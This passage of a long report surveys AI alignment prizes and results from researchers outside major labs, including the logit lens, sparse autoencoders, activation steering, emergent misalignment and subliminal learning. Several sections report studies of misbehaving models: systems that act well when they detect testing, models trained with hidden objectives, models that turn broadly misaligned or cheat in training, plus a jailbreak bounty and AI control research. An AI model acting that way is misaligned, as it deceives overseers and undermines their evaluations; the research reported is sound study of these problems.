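Prizes have also had trouble attracting inventors who could make money another way. The economic historian B. Zorina Khan, in *Prestige and Profit*, matched several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts with patent records from 1750 to 1850. Inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. This is less of a problem for alignment theory, which nobody can patent. It is more like the useful but not very profitable inventions the society rewarded, such as an early lifeboat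 and a magnetic device that protected needle grinders from metal dust.

### What recognition prizes do for a subject

A recognition prize comes too late to pay for the winning work, but it could still attract other people to the subject. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) compared topics whose researchers had won one of 405 prizes between 1970 and 2007 with similar topics in the same disciplines whose researchers had not. Both groups had been growing in much the same way before the award.

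Over the next five to ten years, the prizewinning topics produced 40% more papers than the comparison topics and attracted 37% more newcomers and 47% more star scientists. The growth was greater when a prize was specific to one discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money. Extra research funding did not explain the growth.

Prize committees may be good at spotting topics that are about to grow, before the number of papers rises. If so, the prizes caused less of the growth than these figures imply. The newcomers also had to leave other topics, so the gain to science as a whole may have been less than 40%. A donor who thinks alignment deserves more attention than other subjects would welcome that shift. But most of these prizes came from established disciplines, and a new alignment award would probably take years to have a similar effect.

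### The AI Alignment Prize

Alignment researchers began experimenting with prizes in 2017. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, paid for the AI Alignment Prize, and two writers on the field's forums, Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev, ran it with him. People could enter almost any recent public writing on alignment, including blog posts.

| Round | Entries | Awards | Total paid | Average per entry |
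|---|---|---|---|---|
| November–December 2017 | Over 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
| January–April 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

In *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018) called the contest's first round a success and tripled the prize money they had planned. The first prize went to Scott Garrabrant of MIRI for a list of the ways in which optimising for a stand-in can undermine the real goal. Two of the other five winners, John Maxwell and Alex Mennen, had no affiliation. The judges were not fans of Maxwell's overall proposal but found the philosophy behind it intriguing.

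In the next round, Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2018) gave the first prize to Tom Everitt, of DeepMind and the Australian National University, and his colleague Marcus Hutter. The only unaffiliated winner, Alex Zhu, got $1,000. Across these two rounds, unaffiliated people won $5,000 of the $30,000. The organisers did not report how many entrants were unaffiliated, so this does not show that they were worse than the insiders. Over all four rounds, people working with MIRI won $28,000 of the $60,000.

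Some of the winning work would have happened anyway. Everitt and Hutter's 67-page paper was already under way, and one reader asked why a prize meant to stimulate research should reward it. Someone, evidently Christiano, replied that good alignment work should be well paid in general, and that rewarding only work the prize had caused would push every winner to claim that it had made the difference.

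The prize probably made a difference in at least two cases. Garrabrant's list had been sitting in his drafts for months, about 20% finished, and he thought he would probably not have completed it without the contest, which also got him writing publicly. Vanessa Kosoy won the third round with an essay setting out her research programme. Mowshowitz and Slepnev praised it for explaining why she was working on the problems she had chosen, and she later thought that without the prize she would have written it much later or not at all. A prize of a few thousand dollars can evidently get a researcher to finish and explain existing work, which costs much less than funding the research.

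Alex Turner, who won prizes in the last two rounds, is the closest thing to a successful outsider. As a graduate student researching molecule design, he spent five to ten hours a week of his spare time developing his first winning idea, which was about limiting an AI system's side effects. He later joined Google DeepMind. However, he had a place at a university and did not depend on the project for income.

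The organisers ended the contest after the fourth round because participation kept falling, as Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2019) explained in *Announcement AI alignment prize round 4 winners*. Slepnev thought nobody would do good work "just for a chance at 5K dollars". But money cannot be the whole explanation, because the average payment per entry rose more than fivefold while entries fell by about three quarters. Some readers were discouraged because the winning entries looked too polished to compete with. Another, who had a full-time job, thought a competitive entry would take about a month.

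The discussion produced some good ideas for a better contest. One commenter suggested subtracting any salary or grant the winner had already received for the work, which would direct more of the money to people without employers. Another wanted organisers to commit to offering prizes for some time, so people could expect a reward for ideas that take six months to develop. One of the organisers eventually concluded that beginners needed gradual rewards instead of a single high-stakes contest, and preferred a steady subsidy for study and mentoring.

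### Two contests with narrower questions

Christiano later founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, which ran a larger contest in early 2022. ARC asked for ways to elicit latent knowledge, that is, to get an AI system to tell people what it knows. Its main example was a system that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. If a thief puts a photograph of the diamond in front of the camera, the system might know that the diamond is gone even though the video looks fine. ARC wanted a training method that would make the system answer truthfully when someone asks whether the diamond is there.

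In the contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) described in *Prizes for ELK proposals*, entrants proposed a method, and ARC tried to think of a situation in which it would fail. Entrants could work with pen and paper. Once ARC had published a counterexample, new entries had to deal with it and all the earlier ones. A proposal could therefore win by making progress without solving the problem.

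The first round of the ELK contest drew 30 proposals from 25 people, and the Alignment Research Center's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* lists $70,000 in prizes. Over the whole contest, the center received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, made up of 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. 28% of proposals won a prize or an honourable mention, so the odds were very good for someone who can write an entry in a week.

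Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy and was not a machine learning researcher, would have won $15,000 if he had not been on ARC's board. He estimated that he spent 20 to 30 hours on his proposals, and he did not think they were substantive progress on alignment. The contest did better at finding people who could quickly understand a hard problem. Sam Marks, who won the largest first-round prize while he was a mathematics doctoral student, later joined Anthropic. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI when he won, went on to lead ARC. But both already had strong credentials and might have had similar careers without the prizes.

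The Inverse Scaling Prize (2022–2023) had a more objective test. Larger language models usually do better than smaller ones, and the organisers offered up to $250,000 for important tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted sets of questions, which the organisers tested on models of different sizes. One winning task was to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, and larger models were more likely to give the usual ending.

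McKenzie and colleagues (2023) describe the 11 winning tasks in *Inverse Scaling*. Each received a third prize of $5,000, and the judges gave no first or second prizes, so they spent only $55,000 of the $250,000. One winner entered under a pseudonym, so that prize did not depend on a CV. Wei and colleagues later tested larger models in *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped* and found that performance kept getting worse on only four of the 11 tasks. The contest had correctly measured the trend for the models available at the time.

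Essay prizes are much harder to evaluate. In 2023 Open Philanthropy paid two first prizes of $50,000 each for essays challenging its views on AI. One went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect advanced AI within 30 years. An organiser wrote in a comment on *Announcing the winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that the essays had not changed the judges' views very much, and that other employees might have chosen different winners.

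More recent prizes have been for problems with clearer tests. In February 2025 Anthropic offered rewards for getting past a system meant to stop its model from giving dangerous information about chemical weapons, and paid about $55,000 to four participants. The Center for AI Safety's SafeBench competition awarded $250,000 in 2025 for new tests of AI safety. Judges still had to decide which of those tests were useful, but they could run them.

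### Which alignment problems suit a prize

The Board of Longitude could check Harrison's watch against an independent measurement of Barbados's longitude, but nobody has an equivalent way to measure whether an AI system has the aims its developers intended. A system may behave well throughout a contest because it detects that it is being tested, then behave badly afterwards. A contest that pays for good behaviour on a fixed set of questions also encourages people to train systems for those questions. A new theory may take years to prove useful, and its author will need another income in the meantime.

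Without a clear test, judges have to rely on their own opinions. ARC warned that its rules "aren't fully precise" and that it would award prizes at its discretion. Relying on opinion favours people who already know how the judges think, which removes much of the advantage prizes should offer outsiders. Even if judges hide entrants' names, a writer's unfamiliarity with the field's vocabulary will still show. Judging also takes a lot of time, which the organisers of the AI Alignment Prize considered a bigger burden than the prize money.

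Some alignment problems avoid most of these difficulties. Showing that a safety method fails is often much easier than showing that it works, because one clear failure is enough. Prizes therefore suit searches for prompts that get past a model's safeguards and for counterexamples to a proposed method. They also suit precisely stated mathematical conjectures, since a computer can check a formal proof, whoever wrote it, but someone still has to pick a conjecture whose proof would help with alignment.

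Prize organisers could also create a problem whose answer they already know. Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, trained a model to have a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. A contest could use the same design, with the organisers keeping the answer secret until the end. The main weakness is that a planted aim may be easier to find than one that arose by accident.

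Shared tests can also work with very little money. Works in Progress gives the example of CASP, a contest in predicting protein shapes that has run every two years since 1994. Researchers competed mostly for prestige and made dramatic progress. They knew roughly which methods might work and could compare their predictions with the real shapes. A similar contest could work for detecting deception in models with known secrets, but not for deciding what an AI system ought to value, because that question has no known answer to compare entries with.

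Even with a good test, researchers need to cover their living costs while they work. The Board of Longitude solved this problem for Harrison by paying him in stages. A donor with $100,000 could do something similar by offering 25 prizes of $1,000 for a week's work, then giving the three most promising entrants $25,000 each to continue. Someone with an ordinary job could manage the first stage in their spare time. The donor would still have to pick three people, but could choose them based on their work.

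## Alignment results that came from outside universities and labs

Several well-known results in alignment came from people without doctorates, research posts or research salaries. Like the historical cases, these successes cannot be used to estimate a success rate, but they show what these people had to work with, who used their results, and in one case how soon a lab would have published much the same thing without them.

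### Yudkowsky's arguments

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, to build a superhuman AI as quickly as possible. He assumed that a sufficiently intelligent system would also be good. Within a few years he decided that this assumption was wrong, and his reasons became the founding arguments of alignment.

Intelligence helps a system achieve goals but does not determine what the goals are, so a very capable system could pursue something that people find worthless. Whatever its goal, it would usually achieve more by acquiring resources and preventing people from switching it off. People would probably make mistakes in specifying its goals, because human values are too complicated to state in a simple rule. If the system could improve its own design, they might have little time to correct those mistakes.

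Other people contributed to these arguments. The statistician I. J. Good described self-improving machines in 1965, and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro published the argument about resources and self-preservation in 2008. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought them to a much wider audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Without Yudkowsky, someone else would probably have put the arguments together, though perhaps years later.

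His larger contribution may have been recruiting people to the field. Transformer reports that many of today's prominent researchers credit his writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with their decision to join. A university would have had trouble hiring him to write these. Donors such as the investor Peter Thiel supported the institute instead, which gave him a salary and colleagues for most of his career even though he had no credentials.

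Some of this influence may have been bad by Yudkowsky's own standards. In 2010 the founders of DeepMind used his institute's annual conference to meet Thiel, who became one of their first investors. Yudkowsky now thinks companies like DeepMind are likely to cause human extinction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, called for an international halt to these companies' work.

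### Olah inside the labs

Chris Olah has no degree either, but he did nearly all of his influential research as an employee. His online explanations of neural networks impressed researchers at Google, and Google Brain hired him. In 2015 he and two colleagues published DeepDream, a program that alters a picture to strengthen the response of chosen parts of a network. The altered picture gives some idea of what those parts detect. He later led a project at OpenAI to explain an image-recognition model, InceptionV1, one neuron at a time. Such research into how a network computes its answers is called mechanistic interpretability.

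Some neurons in InceptionV1 were hard to interpret, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. After Olah co-founded Anthropic in 2021, his team there developed an explanation called superposition. A network that has to represent more concepts than it has neurons can spread each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron helps represent many concepts. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small networks do this when each concept appears rarely in the data.

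Much of the later work by outsiders started from this idea, so it depended on research that a lab had paid for and published.

### The logit lens

In August 2020, someone using the name nostalgebraist published *interpreting GPT*, a blog post about a simple way to see what a language model is doing partway through its computation. The post mentions no degree, employer or grant.

The method uses a step that the model already performs. The largest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a list of 1,600 numbers, which 48 layers modify in turn. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the list into a score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens that might come next. Nostalgebraist applied the same matrix after the earlier layers. The first few layers sometimes gave nonsense, but the middle layers usually gave plausible next words, which later layers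 refined. After "model with 175", for example, the top prediction was "million" for a while and then changed to a comma. (The correct word was "billion".)

The work needed only an online notebook and GPT-2, which OpenAI had released publicly. Nostalgebraist first thought the model discarded its input almost immediately. Two commenters suggested measuring each layer's distance from the input as well as from the output, and the new plots showed a much smaller jump. Rare words such as "plasma" remained visible for many layers.

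*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), by researchers connected with the volunteer group EleutherAI, reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for two open language models, BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The researchers trained a small correction for each layer, which made the results more reliable.

In July 2026 Anthropic published another refinement, the Jacobian lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. If *h* is the list of numbers at some layer and *W* is the model's final matrix, the two methods compute their scores like this:

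logit lens: *W* × norm(*h*)

Jacobian lens: *W* × norm(*J* × *h*)

Here "norm" is a rescaling step, and the matrix *J* estimates how a change at this layer affects the final layer, on average over 1,000 prompts. The logit lens is the special case in which *J* changes nothing. When Anthropic applied the new lens to a model it had trained to write malicious code, the words "secretly" and "trick" appeared in the readings.

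*J-Lens A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports that the older logit lens did better than the Jacobian lens at all 11 layers tested in the smallest GPT-2 and at 22 of 23 in the next size up. Someone who audits Google's Gemini models writes in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* that the Jacobian lens will probably be moderately useful, mainly for suggesting hypotheses.

Academics have also adopted the idea. On a teaching page, the Bau Lab, a university research group, credits an "anonymous blog post" with the first attempt at this kind of method. Only four months after the post, Mor Geva and colleagues in Israel published a related technique that applied GPT-style output matrices to individual components of a model.

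### EleutherAI's open models

When OpenAI announced GPT-3 in 2020, it did not let outsiders download the model. That July, Connor Leahy, Leo Gao and Sid Black started EleutherAI on the chat service Discord to build an open equivalent. Most of the volunteers were students or had other jobs. They compiled the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text, and released increasingly large models, starting with GPT-Neo and GPT-J in 2021 and followed by the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX in 2022. Google provided computing power for the earlier models, and the cloud company CoreWeave provided it for GPT-NeoX.

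EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute with paid staff in 2023. That year it released Pythia, a family of models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, with copies saved throughout training so that researchers could study how the models changed. Independent researchers benefited especially, because companies normally let users see a hosted model's answers but not the numbers inside it. Anthropic used text from the Pile, EleutherAI's dataset, to train the small model in its best-known 2023 interpretability paper.

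EleutherAI shows what outsiders can do together with little cash but a lot of donated computing. Companies also began to release comparable models, such as Meta's OPT family in May 2022, so EleutherAI's main effect was probably to give researchers these models a year or so early. Whether that helped alignment overall is debatable, since open models also help people who want to build more powerful systems or misuse existing ones.

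### Two results from small models

Neel Nanda had a mathematics degree from Cambridge and no doctorate when he left Anthropic, where he had worked with Olah. In August 2022, as an independent researcher, he and Tom Lieberum published an analysis of grokking, a puzzling pattern in which a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly does well on them.

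They trained a one-layer network to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. There are only 12,769 possible pairs, so the network can memorise the examples it sees. Nanda found that it eventually learned something more general. It placed each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock, so that adding numbers became adding angles. For a pair *a* and *b*, it then gave each possible answer *c* a score built from terms like this:

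cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*) ÷ 113)

The cosine is largest when *c* is the correct remainder, and the network combined several values of *k* to separate the right answer from its neighbours. The circular method developed gradually while the network still performed poorly on new examples. Performance on new examples improved suddenly when training removed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the circular method.

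Nanda expanded the analysis into a conference paper with academics, including the Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt. Andrey Gromov, a physicist, published a closely related solution for a simpler network in January 2023, five months after the original post. Other researchers found that some networks solve the same problem differently. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that ordinary language models also use trigonometry to add. Google DeepMind hired Nanda, who now leads its mechanistic interpretability team. He was working independently at the time of the original post, but he had learned the subject in a lab.

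Alex Turner's steering experiments also began with a small network, one that moved a mouse through a maze towards cheese. His group recorded the network's internal numbers with and without cheese in the maze, and found that subtracting the difference made the mouse largely ignore the cheese.

In May 2023 they applied the same idea to GPT-2. They recorded the model's activations (the numbers its layers produce) for "Love" and "Hate", took the difference, multiplied it by five and added it while the model was continuing another sentence:

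new activations = old activations + 5 × (activations for "Love" − activations for "Hate")

A sentence that began with hatred now tended to end affectionately. The technique needs no further training, and someone can try it in minutes.

Turner had a doctorate by then and was a postdoctoral researcher at Berkeley. Several of his collaborators had come through MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers. Less than a month later, Kenneth Li and colleagues at Harvard published a similar method for making models more truthful. An earlier academic paper had also steered language models with vectors, but its method needed a separate optimisation to find each vector.

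The technique has spread widely, with mixed results. Turner joined Google DeepMind, where his team tried trained steering vectors on Gemini. The vectors improved truthfulness in one version but did no better than good prompts in the next, and the team ended the project. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested steering on a model that had begun giving harmful answers after training on risky financial advice. Adding an honesty vector reduced the share of misaligned answers from 40.7% to between 21% and 24%.

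### Sparse autoencoders

Superposition creates a practical problem, because a researcher who reads one neuron sees several concepts mixed together. A simple example with invented numbers shows how to separate them. Suppose two neurons represent three concepts:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

If A and B are both present, the neurons read (0.5, 0.87). But 2A + 2B + C gives the same reading, because the three concepts cancel out when added together. If concepts are usually rare, the simpler explanation, A + B, is more likely to be right.

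A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to give such explanations. It receives a model's activations, expresses them as a combination of many "features", and tries to rebuild the original activations from those features. Training minimises the sum of two quantities:

(error in rebuilding the activations)² + α × (total strength of the features)

The second term penalizes using many features at once, and a larger α increases the penalty. Unlike the reader of the example, who knows the concepts in advance, the autoencoder has to learn their directions from millions of activations.

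Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied the method to two Pythia models. To test whether the features made sense, they had a language model describe the text that activated each one, then use the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to other text. On average, the features scored better on this test than individual neurons or the results of standard statistical methods, but the advantage shrank in later layers and almost disappeared in the last one. One feature responded to apostrophes, and deleting it mainly made the model less likely to write an "s" next.

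The five authors were outsiders to varying degrees. Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs listed EleutherAI as an affiliation and gave Gmail addresses. Cunningham had also taken part in MATS, and Ewart belonged to a student-run safety group in Bristol. Robert Huben listed no institution, and Lee Sharkey worked at the nonprofit Apollo Research. CoreWeave provided computing through EleutherAI, OpenAI gave credits for its models, and grants from the LTFF and Open Philanthropy supported Riggs and Huben.

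### Would Anthropic have found it anyway?

Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper on 15 September 2023. Nineteen days later, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a paper by 24 people at Anthropic, reported success with nearly the same method. It seems obvious that Anthropic would have published without the outsiders, since that much work takes longer than 19 days.

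Both teams drew heavily on an interim report on sparse autoencoders that Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published in December 2022, while at Conjecture, a London start-up that Leahy had co-founded. They were responding to Anthropic's paper on superposition, so the idea passed from Anthropic to a start-up, and then to both a group of outsiders and Anthropic itself. Huben recalls in *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* that both teams seemed pleasantly surprised to learn about each other.

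Their experiments differed in ways that made them useful to each other:

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Public models with 6 and 24 layers | Anthropic's own model with one layer |
| Part of the model | Mainly the stream of numbers passed between layers | Neurons inside the layer |
| Training data for the autoencoder | 10 million tokens | 8 billion tokens |
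| Features that stopped responding | Left alone | Reset during training |

Anthropic trained its autoencoder on 800 times as much data and analysed the features in far more detail. The outsiders used larger language models, which anyone could download to check the results. Success in two different settings was better evidence than either paper alone, and Huben describes it as a form of replication.

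Such coincidences are common in science. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Robert Merton, another sociologist, later argued that this is the normal pattern, and that many discoveries seem to have been made only once because rivals abandoned their work when someone else finished first. If he is right, most researchers make discoveries that someone else would have made later, and this applies to Anthropic's team as much as to Cunningham's.

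The other cases fit this fairly well. Related academic work appeared within a month of Turner's post on steering language models, four months after the logit lens, and five months after the grokking analysis. These gaps are only a rough guide to what the outsiders added, because competing researchers who read the earlier result may have changed course or finished sooner because of it, and any who abandoned their work would have left no record.

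A funder also has to decide before anyone knows who will succeed. Suppose that in early 2023 Anthropic had a 60% chance of making the method work within a year, and the outsiders had a separate 30% chance. The chance that at least one team succeeded would be 72%:

1 − (0.4 × 0.7) = 0.72

Funding the outsiders would have added 12 percentage points to the chance that at least one team succeeded. Because both teams did succeed, the grant appears in hindsight to have brought the result forward by only 19 days, which understates its value as insurance. The teams' chances of success were probably not independent, however, because both relied on the same earlier report and could have failed for the same reason.

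The outsiders got the result first, but the method might have spread more slowly without a famous lab behind it. A researcher reviewing Anthropic's paper, *Towards Monosemanticity*, on the LessWrong forum called sparse autoencoders one of the most important recent developments in interpretability and gave the paper much of the credit. The outsiders' paper appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Cunningham later joined Anthropic.

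### How well the method has aged

For about a year, sparse autoencoders looked like a breakthrough. In 2024, Anthropic applied them to a commercial Claude model and found millions of features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Leo Gao, a co-founder of EleutherAI, led a project at OpenAI that trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4.

Researchers then began comparing the method with simpler ones. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks*, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), a DeepMind team that included Nanda, tried to detect users who wanted help with something harmful, even when they disguised the request. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fitted to labelled examples. The probe was almost perfect, including on new kinds of disguise. A single autoencoder feature could not fit even the training examples,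 and a combination of about 20 did noticeably worse than the probe on the new disguises. The team mostly stopped trying to improve autoencoders but kept using them to find problems in datasets.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful* (2025) after testing the method in difficult conditions, such as when data was scarce. Nanda had mentored the two lead authors through MATS, so newcomers helped test the method as well as develop it.

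The usual measures of success for sparse autoencoders were also too easy to satisfy. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on artificial data whose real features they knew. Three of the four leading designs found only 7% to 9% of those features, even though they explained about 71% of the variation in the data. On real language models, autoencoders with partly random features scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones.

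Nick Cammarata, who worked with Olah on InceptionV1 and is now at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that he and others misread the original evidence for superposition. He thinks that flaws in the model's design and weak tools made its neurons look harder to interpret than they were. He finds that after ordinary improvements to the design, at least 99% of neurons in the last layer are easy to interpret. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026) makes a similar case for language models. If this is right, researchers could often study neurons directly and would have less need for sparse autoencoders.

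The method still has supporters. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship published a new variant in its *Circuits Updates* (2026) and called sparse autoencoders "a valuable tool". OpenAI researchers used one to find features that control a form of misalignment in their models. But if Smith and colleagues are right that the field invested too much in the method, getting it 19 days sooner was worth even less than it seemed in 2023.

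### Emergent misalignment and papers by fellows

The most influential recent result from outside the labs is probably emergent misalignment. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The trained model gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, sometimes saying AI should enslave humans. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The apparent intention behind the code therefore seemed to matter more than the code itself.

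The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) puts the rate of such answers at about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the later GPT-4.1. Craig Dickson repeated the experiment with nine smaller open models in *The Devil in the Details* (2025) and found a rate of only 0.68%, compared with 0.07% before the training.

*Nature* published a version of the work in 2026. The project's leader, Owain Evans, has a doctorate from MIT and runs a small nonprofit, Truthful AI. Most of his co-authors worked at universities, nonprofits or the UK AI Security Institute. The team was outside the labs and trained GPT-4o through OpenAI's paid service, but few of its members were independent researchers. No other group seems to have been close to publishing the same result, so this may be a better example than sparse autoencoders of a large counterfactual effect.

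Labs took up the finding quickly. As *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) recounts, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid, who had worked on Turner's steering project, found that a model can also become broadly misaligned after learning to cheat during realistic training. Jan Dubiński, working with Betley and Evans, found that some common remedies only hide the problem. A model may pass general tests and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its harmful training data.

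Fellows did some of the best follow-up work. Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, whom Nanda mentored through MATS, got the same effect by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports. They then found a single direction in the activations closely linked to the misalignment. Adding it to a normal model made as many as 50% of answers misaligned, and removing it from a misaligned model largely restored normal behaviour. In effect, they combined Evans's finding with the kind of vector Alex Turner had used on GPT-2.

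In another 2025 paper, the Anthropic fellows Alex Cloud and Minh Le worked with Evans's group on what they called subliminal learning. They gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The preference carried over only when both models were built on the same original model or a very similar one. The result suggests that a developer who trains one model on another's output could pass on the other model's faults without seeing them in the text.

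These fellows had much more help than nostalgebraist did. MATS offered its summer 2026 participants a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing and a research manager for 12 weeks, with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and several nonprofits. MATS says its fellows have co-authored more than 150 papers. The mentors deserve part of the credit for any success, because they often suggest the question and can recognise a promising result early.

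### Who was really independent

The cases look quite different when sorted by the four senses of outsider:

| Case | No doctorate | From another field | No research institution | No research salary | Help from insiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Yes | Self-taught | No, founded one | No | Donors |
| Olah | Yes | Largely self-taught | No | No | Lab colleagues and computing |
| Nostalgebraist | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently | Apparently | OpenAI's public model |
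| EleutherAI's early volunteers | Mostly | Mixed | Yes | Mostly | Donated computing |
| Nanda on grokking | Yes | No | Yes | Apparently | Earlier training at Anthropic |
| Alex Turner's group | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed | MATS and a university |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Mixed | Mixed | Mostly | Mixed | MATS, grants and donated computing |
| Betley and colleagues | Mixed | Mixed | Mostly no | Mostly no | A nonprofit and OpenAI's training service |

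Only the logit lens, the grokking analysis and EleutherAI's early models came from people working largely without a research employer or a formal mentor. Nanda, who led the grokking analysis, had already worked in a lab, and EleutherAI needed a great deal of donated computing. Nostalgebraist, who introduced the logit lens, is the closest to a lone amateur, though even he may have had relevant training he didn't mention.

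The easiest projects for outsiders used public models and small experiments, and had results that others could check quickly. Each produced a named method or finding, which makes it unusually easy for later researchers to credit. Someone who spent a year showing that an idea doesn't work would be much less likely to appear in the table, even if the work saved other people time.

### Agendas that people abandoned

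MIRI's technical research is the largest example of an outsider agenda that stalled. For years its researchers tried to work out the mathematics of an ideal reasoning agent, expecting this to help people build a safe one. Their best-known result, logical induction (2016), concerns how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. Scott Garrabrant and colleagues treated the probabilities as prices in a betting market and described a way to set them so that no efficiently computable betting strategy can make unlimited profit with limited losses. The theorem is elegant, but the procedure is far too slow to use, and no lab builds its models this way.

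In 2017 MIRI started a different programme and kept most of the details private. It announced in 2020 that this work had largely failed to meet its leaders' hopes. It is hard for other researchers to learn from this work because they can't tell which ideas failed or why. MIRI, which spent several million dollars a year at its peak, made policy and public communication its priority in 2024, and its team working on the mathematics of agents left to continue elsewhere.

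Redwood Research, whose early leaders mostly lacked doctorates, gave up its first research agendas. In 2021 and 2022 it tried to train a model to continue stories while almost never describing anyone getting hurt. People still found ways to make the model fail, and Redwood later admitted that it had described the results too optimistically. It then worked on interpretability and largely dropped that too. Next it developed AI control, the study of how a developer can use a model safely even if the model is trying to cause harm, and labs have taken up this work. A funder who had judged Redwood by its first two years might have missed its most useful work.

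Labs also abandon agendas. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda and colleagues announced that their DeepMind team had moved away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards problems with more direct safety uses. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar change at Anthropic. The team had long tried to break models down into understandable parts, but it now gives more attention to monitoring models and investigating misbehaviour because models increasingly reason without writing their thoughts down.

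So changing direction is poor evidence that outsiders choose worse projects. But unlike Nanda's team, independent researchers have no salary to fall back on when they drop an idea.

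## What became of funded newcomers, and whether credentials predicted it

A few people have followed up whole groups of alignment grantees and fellows, including those who produced nothing. They found many newcomers still working in the field, but none of them compared the newcomers with similar applicants who were turned down.

### Early grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

The LTFF made some speculative grants in its early years. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) looked up the people it had funded in November 2018 and April 2019, once they'd had at least two years to produce something. He rated 23 grants worth $803,650 and left out five others because of possible conflicts of interest.

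| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| Better than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As good as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Worse than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

By this count, 11 of the 23 grants (48%) did at least as well as expected, although they received 41% of the money. Sempere himself put the success rate at 30% to 40%. He found this disappointing, but thought it might mean that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. He found little about six of the grants, so the success rate by this count could be anywhere from 48%, if all six failed, to 74%, if all six succeeded. When he followed up some of the grantees who had seemed inactive, he found that some had produced work but hadn't published it, or had put it somewhere obscure.

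Sempere relied mainly on brief searches of Google and two online forums, so there is no response rate, and he had no comparison group. The 48% is not a success rate for independent researchers, because success meant that he judged a grant to have done as well as expected, and some of the grants weren't for research. One kept a community centre in Moscow open. Another gave Robert Miles $39,000 to make videos about alignment, and his average views rose from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere rated this grant better than expected, but acknowledged that nobody knew whether the viewers became researchers or donors.

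His most useful finding for a funder is that people who had already done the kind of work they applied to do seemed to do significantly better. That favours waiting to fund people until they have shown what they can do unpaid, as Byrnes did in his spare time. But like prizes, this approach shuts out people who can't afford to work for nothing.

The Long-Term Future Fund changed a lot after these grants. By its *May 2021* (2021) grant report, it had a new team of managers, who expected to spend $3 million to $8 million that year, up from $1.4 million in 2020. Sempere's 23 grants are less than 3% of all the grants the fund made before it closed in August 2026.

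### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp puts people interested in the field into small project teams with a research mentor. It reports that one edition had 130 participants and 26 projects. The organisers commissioned an outside evaluation, *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp (Arb Research)* (Holton and Yagudin, 2024).

Arb Research reasoned that a programme this short does most of its good by producing researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. It surveyed and tracked participants, and estimated that 5% to 10% plausibly become AI safety researchers, or about 7 to 13 people from an edition of 130. The preliminary estimate of the cost was $12,000 to $30,000 per new researcher.

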